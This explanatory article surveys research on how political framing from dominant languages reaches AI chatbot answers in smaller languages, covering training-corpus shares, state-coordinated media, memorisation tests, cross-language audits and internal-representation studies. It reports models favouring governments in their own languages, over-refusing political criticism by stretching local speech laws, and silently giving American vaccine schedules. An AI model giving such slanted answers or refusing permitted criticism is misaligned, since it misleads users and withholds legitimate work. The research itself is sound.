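# How political framing from a dominant language reaches AI answers in smaller languages

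## What leakage between languages means and how a model comes to speak many languages

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from huge collections of text, mostly from the web, which has far more text in some languages than in others. People ask the same model political questions in Estonian, Tibetan or Sindhi, and the answers often change with the language of the question. Researchers disagree about the cause. A model trained on little Estonian text may draw on narratives, historical judgments and norms from Russian or English text. It may also know less in Estonian, or follow its safety rules differently in that language.

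### Four answers to one question

Suppose a user asks a model in Estonian who was responsible for the annexation of Estonia in 1940. The four answers below are invented and written in English, though the model would answer in Estonian.

- Local framing: The Soviet Union. Moscow sent an ultimatum and troops in June 1940, staged an election with a single list of candidates, and annexed the country in August. This was an occupation, and the Estonian state continued to exist in law.
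- Russian state framing: Estonia's newly elected parliament applied to join the Soviet Union in July 1940, and Moscow accepted in August. Germany had just overrun much of western Europe, and the Soviet Union had its north-western border to think of.
- English-language framing: Hitler and Stalin. Their pact of August 1939 divided eastern Europe between them, and Estonia fell on Stalin's side. The United States refused to recognise the annexation.
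- Confusion: Germany annexed Estonia in 1940, and the Soviet Union liberated it the following year.

Only the confused answer contains factual errors. The others differ in what they leave out and whom they present as the actor. The Russian state version omits the ultimatum and the troops, while the English-language version presents Estonian history as an episode between two dictators. Framing is this choice of words, causes, culprits and context, which presents an event in one political light even when every stated fact is true. A single noun can frame an event, as when one Estonian text uses *okupatsioon* (occupation) and another uses *liitumine* (joining).

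Russian is the dominant language in this example. It has far more online text than Estonian, and many people in Estonia also read it. Estonian is a small language, where "small" refers to the amount of online text. Small languages include both the official languages of small states and minority languages such as Tibetan. Leakage occurs when a model's answers in a small language contain framing that it learned from text originating in the dominant language. The Russian state answer, given in Estonian, would count as leakage only if the model had learned it from text of Russian origin.

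A model that gives the Russian state answer to a question asked in Russian is showing the home-language effect, not leakage. The home-language effect is a model's tendency to favour a state more when asked in that state's main language than when asked in English. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) documents it for Chinese. The local answer could also reflect a home-language effect, in Estonia's favour. The answer about Hitler and Stalin would illustrate the English default, which is the use of framings and norms from English-language text when the model answers in another language.

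### Why a difference does not prove leakage

Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the English text of a 2019 statement in which Ukrainian civil society groups set out "red lines" for the new president, Volodymyr Zelensky. In one conversation entirely in Russian and another entirely in Ukrainian, Smirnov asked the model to translate the statement, analyse its politics and describe its signatories. The two analyses agreed on most of the facts, but the Russian one described a "quasi-elite" that substitutes itself for the people's mandate, while the Ukrainian one described a "professionalized pro-Western civic elite" and treated its intervention as a legitimate, if contestable, part of democratic politics.

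This does not look like leakage, because the Russian-style framing appeared in the Russian answer and not in the Ukrainian one. The Ukrainian answer's vocabulary resembles that of Western political science, which might reflect an English default or just the way Ukrainian commentators write. Smirnov names two possible causes of the difference between the answers, the text the model was trained on in each language and the political views of the people who rated its answers in each language during training. Comparing outputs cannot separate the effects of the two. Because the comparison used one document and one model, ordinary variation between conversations may also have contributed.

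The Estonian example has the same problem. Suppose the model gives the local answer in Estonian and the Hitler-and-Stalin answer in English. The answers differ, but there may have been no leakage, because the model could have learned the Estonian answer from Estonian text. If the model instead gives the confused answer, a scorer looking for Russian vocabulary might mistake an error about dates for Russian framing, because the answer uses "liberated", a common word in Soviet accounts of 1944. The scorer may be a person or an LLM judge, a language model that researchers use to score other models' answers.

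Agreement between languages can also mislead. If a model gives the Russian state's answer in both Estonian and Russian, comparing the two answers will show no gap, even though leakage may be complete. To establish leakage, researchers need to show that the answer in the smaller language matches framing specific to the dominant language, and then provide some evidence that the model learned that framing from text that originated in the dominant language.

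### How one model learns many languages

Before training starts, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed list. The list for Google's Gemma 3 has about 256,000 entries. Developers derive these lists from samples of text, so frequent strings get their own tokens, while words in small languages tend to break into more, shorter pieces. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a large open text collection, leaves one multilingual model's Armenian and Georgian scores out of a grammar test because its tokenizer produced so many pieces that the computer ran out of memory.

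In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a corpus, a large collection of text. Given a stretch of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. Mathematically, training lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). The model becomes more likely to continue a sentence about Estonia in 1940 the way its corpus usually does, without anyone supplying a separate account of what happened.

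One set of weights serves all the languages. If w is each language's share of the training text, pretraining lowers the sum

L(θ) = w(English) · L(English, θ) + w(Russian) · L(Russian, θ) + w(Estonian) · L(Estonian, θ) + …

where θ stands for the weights and each L on the right is the average error in one language. The same θ appears in every term, so an adjustment that improves the model's Russian can also alter how it writes Estonian. If Russian has a hundred times Estonian's share, it also has a hundred times the pull on the total. Sharing is a large part of why a model can write passable Estonian at all, because what it learned elsewhere about geography or arithmetic carries over. Researchers call a change in a model's answers in one language spillover when training on text in another language caused it. Whether political framing spills over as readily as arithmetic is a matter for experiment.

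Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Later stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant. Using example answers and ratings of the model's own attempts, developers train it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and answer in a chosen manner. Post-training can also change political answers, and may change them more in some languages than in others. For example, a developer might train a model to be careful about territorial disputes in English but hardly check how it handles them in Tibetan. Some developers also train a finished model on more raw text, often to improve it in one language. This is called continued pretraining, and it is one way to make a local model, meaning one built or adapted for a single language community.

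### How much text each language has

Many open corpora start from Common Crawl, an organisation that archives part of the public web and offers the archive for free. Common Crawl publishes each language's share of HTML pages, so a short notice counts as much as a long essay. An automatic detector identifies the main language of each page. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated tally of the August 2026 crawl, lists 122 language codes that each have less than 0.1% of pages. Gujarati, with about 65 million native speakers, has 0.0127%.

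Estimates of English's share of the whole web depend heavily on the method. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites, while OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* puts it at 20% of web pages, almost level with Chinese at 19%.

A cleaned corpus gives a better idea of what a model is trained on. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, built one in 193 language varieties from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, mostly using crawls from between 2012 and 2022. The table gives their document counts, with shares calculated from the total of about 10.5 billion documents that Oepen and colleagues report for the same release.

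| Language | Documents | Share of corpus | Documents in the dominant language for each one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 4.389 billion | 42% | |
| Russian | 884.7 million | 8.4% | |
| Estonian | 8.449 million | 0.08% | 105 Russian |
| Kazakh | 2.637 million | 0.025% | 335 Russian |
| Belarusian | 2.320 million | 0.022% | 381 Russian |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.247 billion | 12% | |
| Uyghur | 442,400 | 0.004% | about 2,800 Chinese |
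| Tibetan | 27,440 | 0.0003% | about 45,000 Chinese |

Population explains little of this. Kazakhstan has many times as many people as Estonia, but Kazakh has less than a third as many documents as Estonian. The ratio of Chinese to Tibetan documents somewhat overstates the gap, because the Tibetan documents are on average five times as long in characters. Counting characters lowers the ratio to about 8,800 to one, but a Chinese character carries more meaning than a Tibetan one, so the real gap is probably between the two ratios. Counts for the smallest languages are also uncertain. *MC²* (2023), a corpus project for minority languages in China, found that an earlier collection had mixed up Uyghur with Kazakh written in Arabic script.

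More crawling has not closed the gap. The successor corpus from Oepen and colleagues has about 30 trillion tokens. Its Ukrainian text grew from 60 billion tokens in the previous release to 81 billion, but Ukrainian's share of the non-English text fell from 0.84% to 0.60%. English rose from 35% to 55% of the whole corpus. Part of this shift comes from how the team cleaned the data. To save computation, they removed near-duplicates only within each crawl for English, Russian and Chinese, but across the entire collection for every other language, so more repeated pages remain in the three languages that already dominate.

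Developers then choose their own mixture, sometimes with side effects. *TokEval* (2026), a project for comparing tokenizers, trained its models on a mixture with 36.9% English web text and 33.4% text in 30 other languages. The software sampled whole documents, so languages with long documents got a larger share. Russian made up 54.2% of the multilingual bytes, up from 32.9% in the source corpus, while Chinese fell from 11.8% to 3.9%. The companies behind the leading chatbots seldom publish their mixtures in such detail.

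None of these figures measures how much text a model has read about the annexation of Estonia in 1940. Estonians surely devote a larger share of their writing to it than Russians do, so the hundredfold gap should shrink on that topic and might even reverse. There is less reason to expect the gap to shrink on a topic that gets an equal share of both groups' writing, such as the war in Ukraine.

### Two routes into an answer

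Russian state framing could reach an Estonian answer through Estonian text (the text route). A site in Estonian translates a Russian news item or repeats Moscow's wording, and the model learns the framing along with the language. Burchell and colleagues found Russian .ru addresses in the data for the languages of all the former Soviet states, though an address does not show the views on a page. English framing can travel the same way. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) provides about 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages, all machine-translated from one pool of 155 million English documents, and it is the largest open corpus for many of Europe's smaller languages. Machine translation changes a document's language but largely preserves whom it blames and what it leaves out.

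In the transfer route, a model can learn a framing from Russian text and reproduce it in Estonian, even if the Estonian training text doesn't contain it, because the model uses the same weights for both languages. Languages that share an alphabet also share tokens, and Waight and colleagues found the largest spillover between such languages. If that pattern holds generally, Belarusian is more exposed to Russian framing than Estonian is, and Tibetan's separate script partly protects it from Chinese framing.

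Readers could not tell the two routes apart from the answer alone, but the routes call for different remedies. Filtering Estonian text would block the text route but would not stop transfer. In principle, researchers could separate the two by training a model only on Estonian. That model could not have transferred anything from Russian, so any Russian framing in its answers must have come from Estonian text. Such models are feasible on a small scale. Oepen and colleagues trained nearly 60 single-language models, including Estonian and Belarusian ones, and tested them on grammar and recognizing names. A political test would need models that can write connected answers.

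There are three competing explanations for the differences researchers have observed. The first is that governments shape the answers through state-coordinated media that enters the training data. State-coordinated media is news text that a government has scripted or selected, wherever it later reappears. The second is that English supplies the framing in every language, so an answer in Estonian or Tibetan frames the topic as an English answer would. The third is that much of the difference comes from weak language skills, safety rules that work unevenly across languages, and data voids, which are topics with so little reliable text that most of the available text is unreliable.

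## The view that state-controlled media shape the answers

A government that controls its country's media also controls much of the text from which a model can learn about that country. State outlets publish a lot of free, uniformly worded text, and censorship removes much of the criticism. On this view, a model answers questions about the country more favourably in the country's main language because it learned from this text. This can happen even if the government never thought about AI and the developer has no sympathy for the government.

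The political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts made an early version of this argument in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021). They trained one set of word embeddings on Baidu Baike, the encyclopedia of the Chinese search company Baidu, and another on Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. The two sets linked concepts such as democracy and freedom with different adjectives. Their essay *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023) applied the concern to AI more widely.

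Both also co-wrote the seven-author *Nature* article by Waight and colleagues, which makes the strongest case for this view in six linked studies. The article also gives an economic reason to expect the effect. State outlets do not depend on subscriptions and can let anyone crawl their text, while independent newspapers put up paywalls and, like the *New York Times*, sue AI companies to keep their articles out of training data.

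The team traces what it calls state-coordinated media, and avoids the word "propaganda" because people often use it as a political weapon. The first of its two collections has 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 that party and commercial newspapers printed, by the team's earlier estimate, on a directive from the central government. The second has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly with the Communist Party's Publicity Department. Most of what the Chinese state does to the media falls outside both collections, so counts based on them probably understate its influence.

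### Official wording in a public corpus

Because the makers of commercial models keep their training data secret, study 1 uses a public corpus, CulturaX. It contains 6.3 trillion tokens and draws on two earlier collections of cleaned Common Crawl text. About 189.5 million of its documents are in Chinese.

To find state wording in them, the team's software split every document into words and listed each run of five consecutive words. A document then becomes a vector, with one entry for every five-word sequence that gives the number of times the sequence occurs. The similarity of two documents x and y is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

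cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The value is 0 if the documents share no sequence and 1 if they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. The team counted a pair as a match if the value was 0.2 or above. Two documents that each contain 500 different sequences, once each, must share 100 of them to reach that threshold. Two research assistants checked a sample by hand. Among pairs with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, one judged that 85.6% involved copying, either between the two documents or from a common source, and the other judged that 94.8% did.

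About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64%. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% and was highest for plenums of the party's Central Committee. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. The rate also depends on how a corpus is assembled. In mC4, one of the collections that make up CulturaX, the rate reached 2.1%, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the project's website. When the team repeated the search with 7.2 million articles from the state news agency Xinhua and transcripts of the main television news, it found the same pattern at higher rates.

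*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for general readers in Good Authority, describes state-produced news as 41 times more common in such a corpus than Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio compares a count of matching texts with a count of web addresses, so it misses Wikipedia text that other sites have copied. The researchers also matched the text of 745,640 Wikipedia articles in the same way as the state news. This fairer comparison still gives a large ratio, about 12.

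Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known Chinese government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches include Xinhua and the central government's portal, but also a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. A developer who removed every known government and news site would therefore keep roughly seven in eight of the matching documents. Waight and colleagues think that most matches come from standard official language that has spread across the Chinese web, and fewer from outlets that had to carry a script. A match shows that a page contains the state's wording, but not that an official published the page or that its author agrees with the passage, since a critic's page that quotes a party resolution at length would also match.

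### What commercial models can recite

CulturaX is not the training data of ChatGPT or Claude, and their developers could have filtered out such text. Study 2 therefore tested whether commercial models could finish sentences written by the Chinese state, since a language model can sometimes reproduce text that appeared often in its training data.

The team used a statistical procedure called lasso regression to select the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish state-coordinated media from the rest of CulturaX, and the 1,000 that best mark ordinary web text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and set it to choose the most probable continuation. They then calculated the edit distance, which is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn the model's ending into the real one, divided by the length of the longer of the two. They counted a phrase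 as memorised if the distance was below 0.4.

Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the ordinary ones. Models recite little of any text, so these percentages are more substantial than they may sound. The team cites an earlier estimate that a model with six billion parameters could reproduce about 1% of its training text.

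Many of the state phrases are slogans. Given the opening of a sentence about Xi Jinping Thought, one model correctly added the "Four Consciousnesses", "Four Confidences" and "Two Upholds" that officials recite after it. The ordinary phrases include legal boilerplate, such as the notice that a site does not endorse the articles it republishes. A model could learn a slogan from foreign reporting or satire, so completing one is weak evidence that it was trained on any particular state article. The team's supplementary test provides better evidence. It used random three-sentence passages from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed, and the models could reproduce some of those as well.

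*Memorization Evidence*, another page on the project's website, extends the phrase test to ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and reports higher rates. These rates are not quite comparable with those of the older models. The newer models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, which gave them more chances to match because the scoring accepts the best-matching stretch anywhere in the output. They were also told to continue the text without comment. These differences do not affect the comparison between state phrases and ordinary phrases within one model, and the state phrases still score higher.

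### The same question in Chinese and English

Training a model on a text does not necessarily change its answers. In study 3, however, extra training on scripted news made a small open model more favourable to the Chinese government, especially in Chinese. If commercial models learned from similar text, they should also be more favourable to China when asked in Chinese. Study 4 tests this prediction.

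The team put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers, so that raters saw each pair in a single language and could not tell which answer was originally in Chinese. Nine research assistants, all fluent in Chinese and familiar with Chinese politics, chose the answer in each pair that reflected better on the country, leader or institution in question. The team had preregistered the questions and design. On 70 questions about China, the raters chose the answer from the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time on average. On 191 questions about other subjects, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is no different from guessing.

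The control questions rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that GPT-3.5 is just more polite in Chinese. The 75.3% figure measures how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much. A pair of answers that were both critical of Beijing, one slightly less so, would count the same as a pair in which one called China a democracy and the other an autocracy.

A larger version used LLM judges and 828 questions about six countries. For questions on China, the judges rated the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, so the bigger models were more affected. Correcting for the judges' errors with a sample labelled by three people barely changed the results. For Britain and the United States, neither language's answers were clearly more favourable across the models,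 but for Russia and North Korea the Chinese answers were more favourable in 53.5% to 77.8% of comparisons, depending on the model and country.

Researchers' questions may differ from those people really ask, so for study 5 the team took 822 Chinese prompts about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share. A referee pointed out that such volunteers may be unusual, so the team added 130 questions from Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu, two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The gap appeared again in every model. In a WildChat sample, half of the political requests were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a text for work, and only 30% were for information or an opinion. Some of the favourable text presumably ends up in documents that other people read without knowing where it came from.

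All these tests used models that their makers have since retired. *Model Audit* repeats study 4 on nine newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, and all nine are more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. In the original study, a refusal went to the judge like any other answer and usually lost, so a model that refused more often in English would have seemed more favourable to China in Chinese even if its framing was the same in both languages. The rerun drops every question that a model refused in either language, and the gap remains. Refusals alone therefore cannot explain the gap, at least in the newer models, though the exclusion may have removed some of the most sensitive questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, refused 23.8% of the questions.

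DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how agreement between languages can mislead. Its Chinese answer won only 59% of comparisons on China, which makes it look nearly neutral. In fact it praises China's political system in English too, as a "whole-process people's democracy". *Cross-Model Audit* gets round this by comparing models with one another. It fits a Bradley–Terry model, the method behind many sports rankings, which gives each combination of model and language a strength s so that

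P(i is judged more favourable than j) = s(i) / (s(i) + s(j)).

On this scale DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most pro-Chinese model in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model.

### Thirty-seven countries

Study 6 extends the language comparison beyond China. If state media are the cause, models should favour a government in its own language mainly where that government controls the press. Text in a language like Spanish reflects the media of some twenty states, so Waight and colleagues kept only national languages with at least 70% of their speakers in a single country. They also required that the language appear in Common Crawl and that GPT-4o translate it reliably. Thirty-seven countries remained. The table sorts them by average rating for 2022 and 2023 in Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

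| Press freedom | Countries |
| --- | --- |
| Good | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Lithuania, Norway, Sweden |
| Satisfactory | Czechia, Iceland, Italy, Latvia, South Africa (in Afrikaans) |
| Problematic | Armenia, Brazil, Bulgaria, Georgia, Greece, Haiti, Hungary, Israel, Japan, Malta, Nepal, Poland, Romania, Serbia, Slovenia, Ukraine |
| Difficult | Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Thailand, Uzbekistan |
| Very serious | India (in Hindi), Pakistan (in Urdu), Tajikistan, Türkiye, Turkmenistan, Vietnam |

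The team asked four models about 134 questions on each country, once in English and once in the national language. LLM judges then compared the answers. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in the national language was more favourable than the English one. In the freest countries, the Claude models showed almost no difference between languages, and the GPT models were somewhat less favourable in the national language. The team suggests that competing media in those countries produce more negative news because readers want it.

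The team repeated the comparison on a sample of questions with Spanish and with Chinese in place of English, in case English text is harsher on authoritarian states than other text is. The pattern held in every case except Claude Sonnet with Chinese. It also held with five alternative measures of media freedom. It was weaker for questions about named leaders, particularly in the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging politicians.

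In the most informative check, the team asked the models about the United States and China, which it calls placebo countries, in all the target languages. If models were just vaguer or more polite in Turkmen and Tajik than in Swedish, their answers in those languages would be more favourable to any country, and the correlation with press freedom would also appear for the United States. It generally did not, so the effect seems specific to a language's own state. The exception was that answers in the languages of less free countries were also somewhat more favourable to China.

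*Cross-National Audit* finds the same relationship in newer models, with China added as a thirty-eighth data point. This rerun also leaves out questions that a model refused to answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions, while GPT-5.5 refused only 2.5%. The filter detects refusals by searching for their usual wording in Chinese and English, so it could miss a refusal in Uzbek unless it ran on translated answers. Some of the languages where this is most likely are spoken in the least free countries.

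### How well the evidence supports the explanation

Study 6 is correlational, as the researchers stress in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*. Countries with a controlled press differ from those with a free press in many other ways. Their citizens may write more patriotically or more carefully even without official involvement. The same problem arises with China, because independent writers in Chinese may also think better of the country than writers in English do. Studies 4 to 6 do not separate the state's text from the public's. Evidence for the earlier steps is also missing for the 37 countries. The team did not search the Vietnamese or Turkmen parts of CulturaX for state wording, or test whether models can recite it.

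Post-training may also explain some of the favouritism. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports a test by Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. Ten models refused 34% of requests to write political criticism about five countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% of requests about five freer countries. Some refusals cited local laws against insulting a king. A model could behave this way without having absorbed any state media, by applying a rule about illegal speech too widely. Data voids could also matter where independent reporting is scarce, although state control of the press often causes that scarcity.

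An anonymous referee for *Nature* raised a different objection, that the result was unsurprising because models are known to reproduce the biases of their training data. The authors replied that one could just as well have expected the opposite, since shared weights or post-training towards values unlikely to favour authoritarian governments might have cancelled the influence of state media. The referee also doubted that an experiment with a concentrated dose of state news resembles commercial training, where such text is a small fraction of the Chinese corpus and appears alongside neutral and critical text. Citing study 1, the authors replied that the fraction is small overall but not in text about leaders and institutions, which the questions cover.

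Proponents of this view infer it as the best explanation of several findings, and do not claim that any single study settles the matter. State wording is common in public training data, commercial models can recite it, and adding more of it shifts a small model's answers. That shift matches the gap in commercial models in both its direction and its dependence on language. Rival explanations each account for part of this evidence. National sentiment would explain the gap between Chinese and English but not the recited slogans, and rules about illegal speech would explain refusals but not the favourable answers that remain once the refusals are gone. For China, the case is strong that state-coordinated media contribute to the gap, but how much they contribute will stay unknown while developers keep their training data secret. For the other countries, the explanation is plausible and rests mostly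 on analogy with China.

Roberts told UC San Diego that the evidence does not suggest that AI companies wanted to please these governments, or that the governments had chatbots in mind when they built their media systems. Now that the effect is public, the governments have a reason to take chatbots into account.

### What would show leakage

Studies 4 to 6 measure the home-language effect, since they use Chinese-language questions about China and Kazakh-language questions about Kazakhstan. They do not test for leakage, such as Russian framing in a Kazakh answer.

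The 70% rule was meant to keep the influence of other states out of the comparison. It does so imperfectly because it considers where speakers live, not what they read or translate. Most Kazakh speakers live in Kazakhstan, but many of them read Russian, and Kazakh websites can carry translated Russian news. The rule also leaves out languages without a state of their own, such as Tibetan, Uyghur and Sindhi. Belarusian is also missing from the 37, although it is an official language.

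Two side results are more relevant to the question. The favourable Chinese answers about Russia and North Korea suggest that answers in a language can reflect one state's view of other countries as well as of itself. That is a precondition for leakage, but the answers were in Chinese, so nothing had crossed into a smaller language. The lean towards China in the languages of less free countries might come from Chinese text, or equally from the local press in countries whose governments are on good terms with Beijing. The check included only 14 questions about China per language, too few to distinguish these explanations.

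The design could be adapted to study the influence of Russian state media by adding questions about Russia, the Soviet past and the war in Ukraine. The 37 languages already include Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Kazakh. Since a favourable view of Russia can also originate locally, researchers would have to count framings that occur in Russian state media but rarely in independent local text or in English.

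The text matching in study 1 cannot trace such framings to their origin, because a Russian article and its Estonian translation share no five-word sequences. One could instead translate Russian state articles into Estonian and search the Estonian part of a corpus for them, using a looser measure of similarity to allow for differences between translators. The phrase-completion test could use Estonian translations that actually circulated online. Detecting the transfer route would require a training experiment, because no search of Estonian text would reveal it.

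### Vaccine schedules

If the explanation is right, any institution that produces most of the text on a subject, in consistent wording, should influence models' answers about it, even without censorship or politics. Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest when the language is rare in training data and largely confined to one country. They tested this on childhood vaccination, where health ministries publish most of the official text and repeat it in a fixed form.

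The team collected 1,128 recommendations from 59 countries, each giving the age for one dose of one vaccine. It asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language, how old in months a child should be for that dose. The questions did not name the country, so the language was the only clue to it. Because the answer is a number, the test is stricter than judging which of two texts sounds more favourable.

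For the 487 recommendations that differ from the American ones, the models were more likely to give a country's own schedule when a larger share of its language's speakers lived there. The team estimates that GPT-4o would do so 8% of the time for a country with 60% of a language's speakers and 16.8% of the time for one with 98%. Sometimes the models named the national health ministry as their source without being asked. This supports the idea that institutions other than state media can influence the answers models give in a language, although languages concentrated in one country may differ in other respects too.

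The local influence was much smaller than that of the United States, whose schedule was the most common answer across all the languages. Claude Opus gave it 64.8% of the time and GPT-4 77.8%. Many countries recommend the same ages, but where the national schedule differed, the models still gave the American age in 50.8% to 68.8% of cases. A parent who asks in a small language may therefore get another country's advice instead of their own country's, with nothing in the answer to show it.

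## The view that English supplies the framing in every language

In the test by Waight and colleagues, the American vaccine schedule was the most common answer whatever language they used. This suggests that models default to English-language framing because so much of their training text is in English, which is a different explanation from state media. If so, an Estonian user has more reason to expect an Anglo-American account of 1940, written in Estonian, than Moscow's account.

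Some researchers look for English framing by examining a model's internal calculations for signs of English, and others compare its answers with the values of the people who speak each language. These methods can give different results. A model could work in something close to English and still give an answer that reflects local values, or its answers could reflect Western values because of post-training, without the model using English internally.

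### Reading a half-formed answer

A model processes text in a series of layers. At each token it holds a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and every layer adds something to it:

h(j) = h(j−1) + the output of layer j.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix U to give every token in its list a score, then uses the softmax function to convert the scores into probabilities. The vector has the same length at every layer, so researchers can do the same with the vector h(j) from a middle layer j by calculating softmax(U · h(j)). This technique, called the logit lens, shows which words the model would favour if its calculation ended at that layer.

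Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2, a family of Meta models whose training text was 89.7% English. One task was to translate French words, such as *fleur* (flower), into Chinese. The team chose 139 Chinese words that, like their English equivalents, were single tokens, so that it could directly compare the probabilities of the Chinese and English words at each layer. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, no language stood out in the first 40. The English word was more probable from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers. Tests in German, French and Russian gave similar results.

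Wendler and colleagues think the model works with abstract concepts that lie closer to English words than to those of other languages. Their result looks like support for a stronger claim, which they quote from a 2023 news article, that the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". But through most layers, only a small part of the vector pointed in directions that U converts into words, and the logit lens misses the rest. They also noticed that the detour through English seemed shorter where a language had its own single-token words. Small languages have few of these, so they may be more exposed to English, although the team tested no small languages.

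Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) make the stronger claim in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* They had four open models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the model's internal layers before the model produced the word. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first. Words such as prepositions and articles seldom did in the two models with the lowest rates. For Mandarin, which shares no spellings with English that could confuse the count, the rate was 71% in Google's Gemma 2 and 41% in Aya, which its developers trained on 23 languages. More multilingual training therefore seems to weaken the effect, though it does not explain every difference between the four models.

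The same researchers also pushed models towards particular topics. They computed a steering vector, such as the vector for "love" minus the vector for "hate", and added a multiple of it to a layer. Vectors computed from English sentences steered the models' French or Dutch output better than vectors computed from French or Dutch sentences. This is better evidence than the logit lens alone, because the researchers changed the output and didn't just decode an intermediate state.

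### English or a shared concept

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, argue that the intermediate form belongs to no language. They ran Llama 2 on two translation prompts, one asking for "book" in Italian and the other for "lemon" in Chinese, and copied the vector from a given layer of the first run into the second. Vectors from the first 12 layers left the answer as "lemon" in Chinese. Vectors from the next few layers changed it to "lemon" in Italian, and vectors from the later layers changed it to "book" in Italian. The model had computed the output language before the concept, so the two can vary separately.

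The team then averaged the vectors for one concept, such as "book", across several languages. The model translated better with this average than with a vector from a single language. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should have been a useless mixture. Six other models gave similar results. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a literal English sentence inside the model, though a shared concept of "book" can still lie closest to the English word.

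Later work complicates the idea of a neutral middle. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) found that Japanese and Korean sentences did not fully join the shared region of Llama 3. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) measured how close parallel Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences from the European Parliament's proceedings lay to the average for each language. In the first, middle and last layers of a small Llama model, at least 98% of Portuguese and Spanish sentences lay closest to their own language's average, so the model retains the language of a sentence throughout. This is compatible with shared concepts, since a vector can carry both a concept and a language label.

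Martins and Dunn also tested 70 sentences that are correct in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as *Este documento será publicado esta semana*. From the fourth layer on, the model tended to place them closer to Spanish, so the influence came from a closely related language rather than from English. The test covered only which language a sentence belonged to, but a similar effect between Belarusian and Russian would matter a great deal for leakage.

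The dispute over English and concepts matters less for political framing than it might seem. If the Estonian *okupatsioon* and the English "occupation" lead to the same internal concept, whatever the model learned about occupations from English or Russian text is also available in Estonian. English has the most influence only because it makes up the largest share of the training data. Martins and Dunn cite earlier work on a Chinese version of Llama in which Chinese took over the central role, so that role appears to go to the largest training language. A model trained mainly on Russian would probably default to Russian framing.

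These experiments do not show which account of a disputed event a model will give, because they used words like "flower" and "lemon" and facts like capital cities, on which English and Russian texts agree. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), which found that the Chinese model Qwen 3 shifts to English earlier in its layers than two comparison models, describes logit lens readings as suggestive, not causal.

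### Whose values the answers match

Researchers can test the outcome more directly with surveys. People in many countries answer the same World Values Survey questions about religion, work, politics and morality, and researchers can ask a model those questions in each country's language. If local text shapes the model's answers, its answers in Turkish should resemble those of people in Turkey.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) reports a study that asked ten models 63 questions in eleven languages. The questions came from the World Values Survey and a survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, and native speakers checked the translations. The study collected 332,640 answers between November 2024 and April 2025. Some prompts asked the model to reply as a human, while others named a nationality. The table gives the correlations between the models' answers and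 people's across 23 World Values Survey questions when the prompt named no nationality. A value of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together exactly from question to question, and 0 that there is no such relationship.

| Language of the question | Correlation with people in that country | Correlation with Americans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russian | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Hindi (India) | 0.25 | 0.70 |
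| Arabic (Egypt) | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Turkish | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Persian (Iran) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Chinese | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Japanese | 0.74 | 0.74 |
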